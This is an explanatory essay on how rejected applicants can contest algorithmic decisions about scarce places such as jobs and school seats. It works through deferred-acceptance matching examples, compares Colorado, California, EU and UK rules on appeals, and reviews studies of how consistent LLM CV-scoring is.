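# Contesting an algorithm's decision when the places are already filled

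## Scarce places, ranking algorithms and the right to contest

Many opportunities, such as school places, jobs and donated livers, are limited in number, and more people want them than can have them. Software now does much of the selection. It scores applicants, rejects some, ranks the rest and, in many school systems, assigns students to schools. It also makes mistakes, and under European data protection law and a growing number of AI ethics codes, people should be able to contest automated decisions about them.

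Contesting a rejection is harder when the opportunity was scarce. By the time the institution finds its mistake, someone else usually has the seat, the job or the liver, and that person did nothing wrong. The institution can take the place back, find another one, offer the rejected applicant something else, such as money or an advantage next time, or do nothing. Drafters of a 2025 Colorado bill used the term "competitive decision" for a rejection that necessarily follows from a favourable decision about someone else. Whether such a rejection should carry a right of appeal is an open question.

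A place here means one unit of a scarce opportunity, such as a school seat, a job, a visa or an organ. Competitive allocation means filling a fixed number of places by comparing applicants, rather than approving everyone who meets a standard.

### Fixed standards and fixed numbers

Much of the writing about contesting algorithms uses loan decisions as its example. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a lender that wants to know whether an applicant will repay. A machine learning model estimates the probability of repayment, p(x), from the lender's data x on the applicant. The lender approves the loan if p(x) is greater than a threshold τ, which it has chosen beforehand according to how much risk it will bear.

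The lender's decision depends only on the applicant's own data and the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.8 and the lender has recorded the applicant's salary wrongly, so the estimate is 0.75 when it should be 0.85. The lender corrects the salary and grants the loan, and no other customer's decision changes.

In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) describe a lender with money for only k loans. A model scores all N applicants, the lender ranks them, and the top k get loans. The threshold is the score of the k-th applicant, so it depends on everyone else's scores. With two loans and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the threshold is 0.8. If the third score should have been 0.85, correcting it raises the threshold to 0.85 and the applicant on 0.8 loses a loan, although the lender made no mistake about that applicant. Correcting it to 0.78 instead would leave the same two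 people with loans. But as long as the lender has only two loans, any correction that brings one person in puts another out. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) starts from the same point, that giving to one person under a strict limit leaves less for the others.

Whether a decision is a competitive allocation depends on whether numbers are limited, not on the kind of good. A loan is allocated competitively if the lender's budget runs out before its supply of acceptable borrowers does; otherwise, the lender is applying a fixed standard. Hiring can involve both, as when applicants must reach the pass mark on a typing test (a fixed standard) and then compete for a single vacancy. People can also compete when there are enough places for everyone. *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) studied how a district should design its rules for assigning pupils to schools, and assumed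 that it had enough seats for all of them, but families still competed for the popular schools.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the moving threshold mostly in connection with algorithmic recourse, which is advice to a rejected person about what to change before applying again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers an institution that always accepts the same fraction of applicants. If many rejected applicants follow the advice, scores rise and the institution has to raise its threshold to stay within its capacity. Someone who did exactly as advised may then fail again, even though the scoring model has not changed. Fonseca and colleagues simulated applicants who reapply over many rounds while newcomers join them, and found that the advice was reliable only under a small set of conditions. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive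 Environments*, found in a mathematical model that the people selected first set the benchmark for the rest, which widened the initial gaps. These results depend on assumptions about how rejected people behave, but one applicant's outcome would depend on other applicants' scores under any such assumptions, because places are limited.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which looks forward to a future decision, from contesting, which looks back at a past one. When people compete for places, looking back raises a problem that the loan model does not have. For Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision is correct in one sense if it matches the truth about the individual, as when a lender refuses people who would default and approves people who would repay. If two candidates for one vacancy would both do the job well, rejecting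 either is incorrect in this sense, and the employer cannot put it right without wrongly rejecting the other. For scarce places, it is better to compare the outcome with the corrected match, which is the whole allocation that the same rules would have produced without the error. An applicant has a complaint about the outcome if the corrected match would have given them something better.

### Where algorithms enter

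The earliest point is scoring. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives the examples of the MELD score, which measures how severe a patient's liver disease is, and the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire score that homelessness services use to measure vulnerability. In hiring, the score is usually an estimate of how well a CV fits a job. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms by sending copies of one CV to ten identical job listings. Its report, *Humanless Resources?*, found that both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and that on one of them, Talenteria, the difference was large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The test was small and used invented candidates, so it is little evidence of how many real applicants lose out this way, but it does show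 that a score can change when nothing about the applicant has.

The next case is screening out. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all of which had bought their screening from the same vendor. The vendor's models label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer sees the label when deciding. The researchers calculated that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone forward if the tool had recommended them as often as it recommended the most favoured group. If the tool can recommend any number of people, the label is a fixed standard, and all 40,000 could have gone forward without displacing anyone. The employers would have had no more jobs to give, though, and applicants who meet a fixed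 standard at one stage often have to compete at the next.

Ranking may follow scoring, or a tool may do both at once. In the *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint*, filed in the United States in January 2026, job applicants allege that Eightfold's software rates candidates from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success" and ranks them against one another, and that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates before anyone has read their applications. They also allege that applicants had no opportunity to correct inaccuracies, as Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reported. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law What Employers Must Know*.

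Employers mostly leave the last step, the final assignment, to people, but school systems often use a computer. The computer takes in the pupils' lists and the schools' rankings and returns a complete allocation, so school admissions show most clearly how one pupil's result depends on another's.

### The parts of contestability

People disagree about what contestability covers. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. They found no shared view of contestability, except that it protects individuals. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it more widely, to cover the whole procedure from telling people their rights to giving them a remedy. The wider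 definition is more useful for scarce places, and it helps to divide it into notice, reasons, correction of data, review and remedy.

Notice means that the applicant learns that a decision has been made and how to challenge it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports of American state agencies that used algorithms without telling people that a decision had been made, or without telling them how to appeal.

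A common type of explanation for a decision is the counterfactual, which states what would have changed the outcome, such as "with one more internship you would have had an interview". In a competition, that statement is true only if the other applicants stay the same.

Freiesleben and colleagues count an incorrect data entry as grounds for reversing a decision if the correct entry would have led to a different outcome.

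Huang and Grote argue that starting a review requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, while overturning the decision requires stronger evidence. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance leaves open how the review should work.

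The remedy is what an applicant gets if the review finds in their favor. Huang and Grote use "revocation" as shorthand for several responses, including correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. For a loan with a fixed threshold, these have much the same result, since an applicant rejected over a wrong salary figure gets the loan when the procedure is rerun with the right one. When applicants compete for limited places, the results can differ. An employer can reconsider one candidate and still have no job to offer, and a district that reruns its admissions with one corrected score may move pupils who never complained. Scarcity also makes the steps before the remedy harder, because an applicant who wants to show that the result was wrong may need to know something about the rivals. An institution can still give notice, reasons and a review after the places are filled, but it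 may not be able to provide a remedy, so most of what follows is about remedies.

### Deferred acceptance

Whether an applicant should have had a place depends on the rules used to allocate the places. The best-studied set of rules is deferred acceptance, a matching algorithm that holds offers provisionally until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. A group of medical schools developed it in the early 1950s to place interns, and the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley formulated it independently in 1962. *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson, 2022) lists Boston, Chicago, Denver and New York among the American cities that have adopted versions of it, and Chile, Finland, Ghana and Turkey among the countries.

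New York's old system shows why a city would want to coordinate school offers. Schools there sent out offers independently, and in 2003 only about half of applicants got any offer at first, while a third of that half got several. About 30 per cent of applicants ended up at a school that was not on their list.

The algorithm uses the number of places at each school, each applicant's ranking of the schools, and the applicants' priorities. An applicant's priority is their position in the order in which a school or employer would admit people. It may depend on an exam, having a sibling at the school, living nearby or a lottery. Das adds that institutions differ in whom they want to prioritise, as transplant systems often favour the sickest patients, while a selective school may favour the pupils who are already strongest.

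In the first round, everyone applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds as many applicants as it has seats, in order of priority, and rejects the others. In each later round, everyone rejected in the previous round applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares its new applicants with the ones it is holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, which can include applicants it had been holding. The provisional places become final when no rejected applicant has another school to try.

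Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson give an example with three students and three one-seat schools, here called North, South and West. Student 1 prefers South, then North, then West. Students 2 and 3 both prefer North, then South, then West. North's priority order is 1, 3, 2, while South and West both use 2, 1, 3.

In round one, student 1 applies to South, and students 2 and 3 apply to North, which holds student 3 and rejects student 2. In round two, student 2 applies to South, which ranks student 2 above student 1 and so rejects student 1. In round three, student 1 applies to North and displaces student 3. South rejects student 3 in round four, and in round five student 3 gets the free seat at West. The result is student 1 at North, student 2 at South and student 3 at West. Students 1 and 3 each lost a seat they had provisionally held, only because a student with higher priority applied for it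 later.

Immediate acceptance, which Boston used until 2005, has similar rounds, but a school's admissions are final as soon as it makes them. In the example, students 1 and 3 would keep the seats they got in the first round. Student 2, who has the highest priority at South, would apply there after it was full and be placed at West.

Under immediate acceptance, student 1 has the seat at South, although student 2 prefers South to West and has higher priority at South. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call this justified envy. An applicant has justified envy if they prefer a place whose holder has lower priority for it. An allocation is stable if it contains no justified envy and no applicant prefers an empty place to their own.

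Deferred acceptance always produces a stable allocation. Suppose an applicant prefers a certain school to the one they got. They must have applied to that school earlier and been rejected because it was full of people with higher priority. Since then, the school can only have replaced those people with others who have even higher priority.

A stable assignment can leave students with places they would rather trade. Students 1 and 2 would both be happier if they swapped North and South, but student 3 would then have justified envy of student 2 at North. Where schools rank students differently, a district may have to choose between respecting every priority and giving some students a place they prefer without giving anyone else a worse one.

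A procedure is strategy-proof if no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants if they can list as many schools as they like. New York's limit of twelve forces some families to leave out schools they think they have no chance of getting into. Immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof, and Boston's official school guide used to advise parents to consider "less popular schools" for a better chance at their first choice.

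### Four applicants and three places

A smaller example is enough to compare remedies. Places A, B and C have one opening each. Four people apply, and each place ranks them by the same score: Ana has 90, Ben 80, Cleo 70 and Dan 60. All four prefer A to B and B to C, and would rather have C than nothing. Deferred acceptance runs as follows.

| Round | Applications | Provisional holder | Rejected |
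|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan to A | Ana | Ben, Cleo, Dan |
| 2 | Ben, Cleo and Dan to B | Ben | Cleo, Dan |
| 3 | Cleo and Dan to C | Cleo | Dan |

Dan has nowhere left to apply, so the algorithm stops. Ana gets A, Ben gets B, Cleo gets C and Dan gets nothing. The cutoff for a place, meaning the score or priority of the last person admitted to it, is 90 at A, 80 at B and 70 at C. These cutoffs come from the scores of the people who applied and were not set in advance, so a stronger fifth applicant would raise at least one of them.

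This is the only stable allocation. Ana has the highest score and wants A, so she would have justified envy if anyone else had it. Once she has A, the same reasoning puts Ben in B and then Cleo in C. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson prove a general version: when all schools share one ranking, deferred acceptance gives the same result as calling applicants up in order of rank and letting each take the best place left. Immediate acceptance would also give this result if everyone ranked the schools honestly. But Cleo could then do better by putting B first. She would get B in round one, while Ben was being rejected from A, and Ben would get C.

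Real priorities are often messier than this, as North and South showed, and applicants seldom all rank the places in the same order. But eight selective high schools in New York City have admitted pupils on the results of one test, and places A, B and C could be three of those schools with one seat each. The example also makes it easy to see how one applicant's place depends on another's. Each applicant would prefer the place of the person just above, so an error in one score can move several people.

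The scores given here are the true ones, so whatever error a program might make about these four, the corrected match places Ana at A, Ben at B and Cleo at C, and leaves Dan without a place.

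## Laws that limit appeals when someone else has the place

Suppose a clerk enters Cleo's score as 50 instead of 70. Deferred acceptance then gives place C to Dan, who has 60, and Cleo gets no place. A legislature can let Cleo appeal even though Dan has the place, refuse her an appeal because he has it, or allow an appeal only where one is reasonable. Colorado's legislators drafted a version of each rule between 2024 and 2026.

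### Colorado's 2024 act and 2025 bill

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, education, credit, housing and similar matters. It required organisations using such systems to give anyone they turned down the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an opportunity to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Applicants did not have to point to an error before appealing. The act made an exception where an appeal was not in the person's own best interest, for example because delay might endanger their life, but it made none to protect someone else who had gained from the decision. It also did not specify what an organisation should do after a successful appeal. Colorado replaced the act before it ever applied, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for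 the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

A failed 2025 bill to amend the act, the Colorado General Assembly's Senate Bill 25-318, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have narrowed the right to appeal. Under the bill as introduced, a person could appeal only if the decision was neither a "competitive decision" nor a "time-limited decision". The decision also had to be adverse because of incorrect personal data or unlawful information or inferences, even if it concerned a loan or another good that nobody was competing for. An applicant could not appeal if the data were correct but the model had misjudged them.

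The exclusion for competitive decisions affected only the appeal. The deployer still had to let the person correct the data and send a notice with the main reasons, the system's role, and the categories and sources of data that had counted against the person. Cleo could have found out that the program had used a score of 50, had the score corrected to 70, and still not received a place.

Other clauses in the bill took away more appeals. The duties to allow correction and appeal applied only where the system's output settled the matter without "meaningful human involvement", which meant a person who considered the available data and had the authority to change the outcome. Smaller deployers could avoid both duties on certain conditions, with a size limit that was to start at 500 employees and fall to 100 by 2029. An employer of any size recruiting from outside could avoid both duties and the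 notice of reasons if it used the system for the purposes its developer had disclosed and met a few other conditions, such as making the developer's impact assessment available. The bill's only example of a competitive decision is a job with no openings left, but most outside applicants for such a job would already have had no right to appeal. The exclusion for competitive decisions would therefore have mattered mainly for promotions, school places, housing and employers that did not meet the conditions.

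### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of a competitive decision begins with the condition that "a favorable decision has been made regarding another consumer", but the bill did not specify when to apply this test. A deployer could send its notice up to thirty days after the decision, so a job that was open when the system rejected an applicant might have been filled by the time the notice arrived. The applicant could appeal if the test applied on the day of the rejection, but would have lost that right before having a chance to use it if the test applied on the day of the appeal.

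The words "another consumer" cause a smaller problem. The 2024 act defines a consumer as a Colorado resident, and the bill did not change that definition. If Dan lives in Wyoming, then on a literal reading the decision in his favour is not about another consumer, and Cleo keeps her appeal. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a court would probably try to avoid that result.

The favourable decision must also be one that "necessarily entails an adverse decision for the consumer". C has one opening, so giving it to Dan entails refusing it to Cleo. But this is true only while the number of places stays fixed, and the definition treats a hospital with one donated liver the same as a company that has chosen to hire one person but could afford two. The definition also applies whether or not the favourable decision was right. Dan has C only because of the clerk's mistake, but Cleo would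 still have lost her appeal because he has it.

The definition ends with an example, a decision about "a job opportunity for which there are no remaining openings". The example is wider than the general wording before it. Suppose an employer with ten openings rejects a nurse because its software has wrongly recorded that she has no licence. Nobody else's success caused that rejection, since all ten jobs were still open. Once the employer has filled them a month later, the example probably bars her appeal, although the general wording allows it.

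### Applying the definition

Hiring software often rejects people long before anyone has an offer. If it rejects an applicant three weeks before the employer makes an offer, nobody has the job yet, so the rejection is not competitive for the job. It may still be competitive for the interview. If the software applies a fixed standard, the rejection doesn't follow from a favourable decision about someone else, but if it picks the best ten applicants, the employer could say that the interview was the scarce opportunity. An applicant would need to know which kind of software the employer used to know whether they had a right to appeal.

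These laws are harder to apply to a waiting list. Suppose a school puts Cleo fifth on its list when her true score would have put her at the top. She has not necessarily been refused a place, because a pupil may drop out and free a seat. Cleo could therefore argue that there is no competitive decision until the list closes, but the school might answer that there is no adverse decision to appeal until then either. The school might also argue that the top of the list is a scarce position, which someone else now has. On that argument, Cleo would lose her appeal even though correcting the list would not take a seat from anyone.

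With rolling admissions, a college decides on each application as it comes in. Suppose it rejects Cleo in November with thirty seats left and fills the last one in March. In November, the college did not have to reject her to admit someone else. It was either applying a fixed standard or holding seats for better applicants who might apply later. A seat would still be available if she appealed in December but not if she appealed in April, although the decision and the error would be the same.

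The general wording is about one favourable decision and its consequence, which causes trouble when there are several identical openings. Suppose a warehouse hires the top ten of forty suitable applicants for ten identical jobs. The rejection of the applicant ranked eleventh follows from the ten offers together, not from any single offer. The drafters presumably meant the offers to count together, since their example refers to "remaining openings".

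The bill also set no minimum period for keeping a place open and did not require employers to send notice of a rejection before making the offer to someone else. An employer that made its offer at ten o'clock and sent out rejections at eleven would have met every part of the definition. This could happen without a bad motive, since software can make the offer and the rejections at the same moment. Deferred acceptance always works this way, so if a deployer had used it to assign school places, every refusal for lack of a seat would have been a competitive decision from the start.

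The exclusion for time-limited decisions might have denied appeals to even more people. It covered decisions about a good, service or opportunity with "an end or expiration date" set before the decision-making process began, such as a seat for a school year or a job that must start by a certain day. The date did not need to have passed, or even to be near. If a landlord advertised twenty empty flats for the twelve months from September, an applicant wrongly rejected by the landlord's software would have had no appeal, even with nineteen flats still empty.

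### The 2026 act and "commercially reasonable" review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with ones that take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to automated decision-making technology, including software that produces rankings and scores, when its output "materially influences" a decision. Adverse outcomes include denying a person "selection for" an opportunity, so losing a competition counts.

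After an adverse outcome, the applicant may ask for instructions on correcting wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision. Neither the definitions nor the section on these rights excludes competitive or time-limited decisions. The 2025 bill's requirement that the decision rest on wrong data or unlawful inferences is also gone.

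That second change matters because the act does not require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Cleo can ask for a correction if the clerk typed 50 instead of 70, but human review is her only route if a model gave her 50 from accurate data. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Overriding Cleo's refusal means either finding another place or taking C from Dan, and the section on review has no rule for choosing between them. Revoking someone's opportunity is also an adverse outcome under the act, but Dan could ask for a review only if automated output had materially influenced the decision to remove him.

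Schools covered by the federal law on student records may use their existing complaint and appeal procedures if these give families a reasonable way to request correction and, where the act applies, reconsideration. In practice, the district's own rules will therefore govern appeals over many school places.

The act does not define "commercially reasonable". In May 2026 Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, hoped the attorney general would explain the phrase, and gave high-volume hiring as an example of what employers were unsure about. The legislature had told the attorney general to adopt rules by the start of 2027. A first draft came out in August and an interim draft in October, and the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November.

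According to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), the August draft contained factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable. The sector examples in that draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), include competitions. In one, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer must tell the other 77 about their rights, including human review, and can do so in a notice that federal law already requires. The Department evidently thought the act still covered applicants who lost to a rival. In another example, software removes an applicant before interview because the application is incomplete. The employer has to say what was missing, but need not accept the missing information until the applicant asks for human review. If the employer then refuses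 the review as commercially unreasonable, the draft gives the applicant no other way to have that information considered.

MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes two more provisions of the August draft that affect filled places. One reversed the usual presumption to favour the applicant where the denial was severe, irreversible and concerned a basic human need. A denial of something scarce is often irreversible because someone else now has it. The draft would therefore have favoured review for an applicant denied the last subsidised flat in a town, whereas the 2025 bill would have refused an appeal. A job or a seat at a preferred school would be harder to describe as a basic need.

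The other provision required deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. Suspending an agency's decision to stop someone's benefit means continuing the payments. Suspending an employer's rejection of a candidate means keeping the job open, which is possible only if the candidate asks for a review before someone else accepts the job.

Businesses wanted the right to review cut back, mainly because of cost. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked for permission to refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as those on job applications and credit cards, where reassessing them would be commercially unreasonable. Its argument is about the number of reviews, not a shortage of places, since a bank that turns down a credit card application has not run out of cards. Under such a rule, a large employer could refuse review while the job was still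 open, and a small one with three applicants might have to offer it after the job was filled.

The United States Chamber of Commerce objected to parts of the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as threshold-based eligibility checks. That would exempt many fixed standards but not competitive rankings. Loan applicants would lose review while applicants for a single job would keep it, almost the opposite of the 2025 bill's effect. Crenshaw also objected to the draft's treatment of a person's final rank as personal data to be handed over on request.

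*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, describes parts of the adopted rules. If an employer looks at a rank or score before or while making a decision, the rules create a presumption that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of other substantial information, but not if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list and looked at nothing else. Once the act covers a tool, the employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and may not use AI to help with the review.

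Those deadlines apply to the review, and a job can easily go to someone else within 45 days. An employer that wants to refuse review because the job is filled has to argue that review is not commercially reasonable. That argument is awkward, because checking Cleo's file costs the same whether or not Dan has started work. The check can do less for Cleo once he has, but that counts against review only if the employer may weigh the benefit to the applicant against its own costs. Even then, the words "to the extent" suggest that the employer might have to do something smaller, such as checking the score and correcting its records, before it could refuse altogether.

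These readings may go untested for a while. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and businesses have 60 days to fix violations. Staney reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### California's exception for hiring and admissions

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. They apply to companies whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds, and only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision and use another process, or let them appeal afterwards to a person who has the authority to overturn it.

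An opt-out would avoid much of the difficulty with filled places, because people use it before the decision, when nobody has the place yet. But a business need not offer the opt-out or the appeal for an admission, acceptance or hiring decision if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to perform, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

This exception depends on the kind of decision, not on whether places remain. A company may use it whether it has a single vacancy or is hiring everyone it can find. It does not apply to housing, so a landlord whose software chooses among forty applicants for one flat must offer an opt-out or an appeal. Even in hiring, a program that ranks candidates by how long they are likely to stay is arguably not assessing their ability to do the job. If so, an employer using one would owe them the opt-out or appeal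 even if the job had been filled.

Because the exception requires that the software "works," a rejected applicant in Cleo's position could argue that the business no longer qualifies if the program regularly misreads exam scores. A single typing error by a clerk would hardly be enough, since the program correctly processed the score it received.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. Article 22(3) gives the person the right to contest a decision based on a contract or consent. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable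 safeguards. A public system for assigning school places may well run under a national law, in which case a pupil's right to contest the decision depends on that law.

European data protection authorities addressed competitive hiring in guidelines they revised in 2018, using the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job and may need software to produce a shortlist. They treated the automated shortlisting as potentially necessary for entering into a contract, which brings the rejected applicants under Article 22(3). That article does not remove the right to contest the decision once someone else has the job, but it does not oblige the employer to give the job to a successful challenger either, so a successful challenge may gain the applicant very little.

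The main limit in Europe is that Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer whose recruiter seriously considers each candidate is therefore outside it, whatever ranking the recruiter saw, though Colorado's 2026 act may well cover that employer. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this difference in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's ranking of job applicants if employers draw strongly on it.

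The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions let organisations make more decisions without human involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article has no exception for cases where someone else already has the place and, like the EU text, no rule on what happens to that person.

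Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people only a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and school admissions, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An employer can explain this just as well after filling the job.

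The table sorts these laws by what happens to a rejected applicant's rights when the place has gone.

| Law | Rights after a rejection | Limit when the place has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | Reasons, correction, appeal | No provision; human review only if technically feasible |
| Colorado, 2025 bill (failed) | Reasons and, for decisions without meaningful human involvement, correction and appeal | Explicit exclusion of the appeal |
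| Colorado, 2026 act | Reasons, correction, human review | Feasibility qualifier: review only as far as commercially reasonable |
| California, 2027 rules | Information and a human appeal, unless the business offered an opt-out | Explicit exception for many hiring and admission decisions, whether or not the place has gone |
| EU GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest solely automated decisions | No provision |
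| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | No provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | No provision |

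## What counts as an error and whom it harms

Colorado's 2025 bill would have let a person appeal over incorrect personal data, but not over a model's wrong assessment based on correct data. Separating the two complaints is practical when places are scarce, because an institution can give an applicant the place they should have had only if it can work out what the allocation would have been without the error. For some errors, that is impossible.

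An applicant can lose a place because the input data are wrong, as when a clerk types 50 instead of Cleo's 70. Someone may also apply the rules wrongly, for example by overlooking a pupil's sibling priority or sorting a list in the wrong order. In both cases, the institution can find the corrected match by running the procedure again with the right score or rule. A corrected match is harder to find when the score predicts badly, so that a weaker candidate ranks above a stronger one despite accurate data, or when two applicants are so close that chance decides between them.

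### Scores that predict badly

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models could pick the better of two CVs. They began with a CV that met a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger. When the two differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the stronger CV in 83 to 90 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87 to 93 per cent. When they differed by three, both models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. In most of the failures, the model refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

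If one CV contains everything relevant in the other and something more, ranking it lower is a mistake by any reasonable standard. But this shows only that the two people are in the wrong order, not where either belongs among 300 applicants. The test also doesn't apply to most pairs, because each candidate will have something the other lacks.

Suppose a school's rule is to admit the pupils with the highest scores from a particular model. The model's score is then the priority itself. Running the same rules again on the same data gives the same result, so there is no corrected match to compare it with. A rejected pupil who argues that the school should have used a better model is asking for different rules.

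The complaint is stronger if the rule names a goal and the score only estimates it. Suppose a hospital has promised places in a care programme to the patients who will be sickest next year, but ranks patients by predicted health spending. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a hospital programme where earlier researchers found that the Black patients selected were considerably sicker than the White patients selected. That is good evidence that the score ranked Black patients too low as a group, but it doesn't identify which patients should have had a place.

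Replacing a bad score with a good one may not identify them either, because there can be many good ones. Jain and colleagues point out that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if the aim is just to choose qualified people. They also simulated a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients and trained many models that predicted illness almost equally well. Any two of the resulting allocations agreed on about 95 per cent of patients, so for roughly one patient in twenty the result depended on which of the two models the hospital used.

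England's rules on school appeals treat a badly applied rule and a bad measurement differently. Under the *School Admission Appeals Code 2022* (2022), a panel must normally uphold an appeal if the school applied its admission arrangements incorrectly and the child would otherwise have got a place. If parents say their child had a bad day at a grammar school's entrance test, and the school has no review process of its own, the panel needs evidence that the child is of the required standard, such as school reports. Where another admission would harm the school, the family's case must also outweigh that harm. For a sixth form with entry requirements, the panel may not assess the child's ability itself and considers only whether the school's decision was reasonable on the information the school had.

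### Chance near the cutoff

Identical CVs can get different scores, as Privacy International's test showed. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored the same 572 CVs, grouped by occupation into pools of 41 to 65, seven times with each of four systems. The five CVs with the highest average score in each pool formed the reference shortlist. In a single run, an average of 18 per cent of the shortlist dropped out of the top five with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models gave coarse scores that often tied at the cutoff. With JEV, a specialised model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, 3 per cent dropped out. With a similar model called Laya, none did.

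The scores themselves were fairly steady. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for a given CV typically varied by about 1.4 points out of 100. Another study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), found that scores moved by less than a point on average between runs, and judged the scoring broadly consistent. Variation this small is unlikely to affect most applicants, but losing one point is enough to remove someone just above the cutoff.

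A system that always gives the same document the same score can still be arbitrary. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote invented CVs without changing the qualifications in them. The rewrites padded the text, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, or imitated the damage that file conversion does to a layout. Depending on the model, 29 to 46 per cent of comparisons between two candidates came out differently. These were small open models, and larger ones may be steadier. Chen and Xiao call the changes instability, not error, because a change could also correct a wrong decision. Since no layout is the correct one, an applicant cannot ask for the score they would have had with the right layout.

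Suppose a candidate ranks fifth on average over many runs of the algorithm but sixth in the one run the employer used. If the employer's rule is to interview the top five from a single run, it made no error. If the rule is to interview the five people who best fit the job, the average is a better estimate of fit than any one run, and the candidate has a fair complaint. Unless the employer has stated which rule it follows, it can't tell whether it made a mistake.

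### The but-for test

For errors that have a corrected match, the usual test is whether the applicant would have got the place without the error. In a competition, that means whether they would have cleared the cutoff. The *School Admission Appeals Code 2022* uses the same test, so if the child would have missed out anyway, the family cannot win the appeal on the ground that the school made a mistake. The panel then weighs the family's reasons against the harm of admitting another pupil, as it would without the mistake. In infant classes, where the law sets a limit of 30 pupils per teacher, the panel must dismiss such an appeal if the refusal was otherwise reasonable.

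The test is simple if every place uses the same score and only one score is wrong. Cleo's true score of 70 is above Dan's 60, the cutoff that the clerk's error produced at C, so she would have got C.

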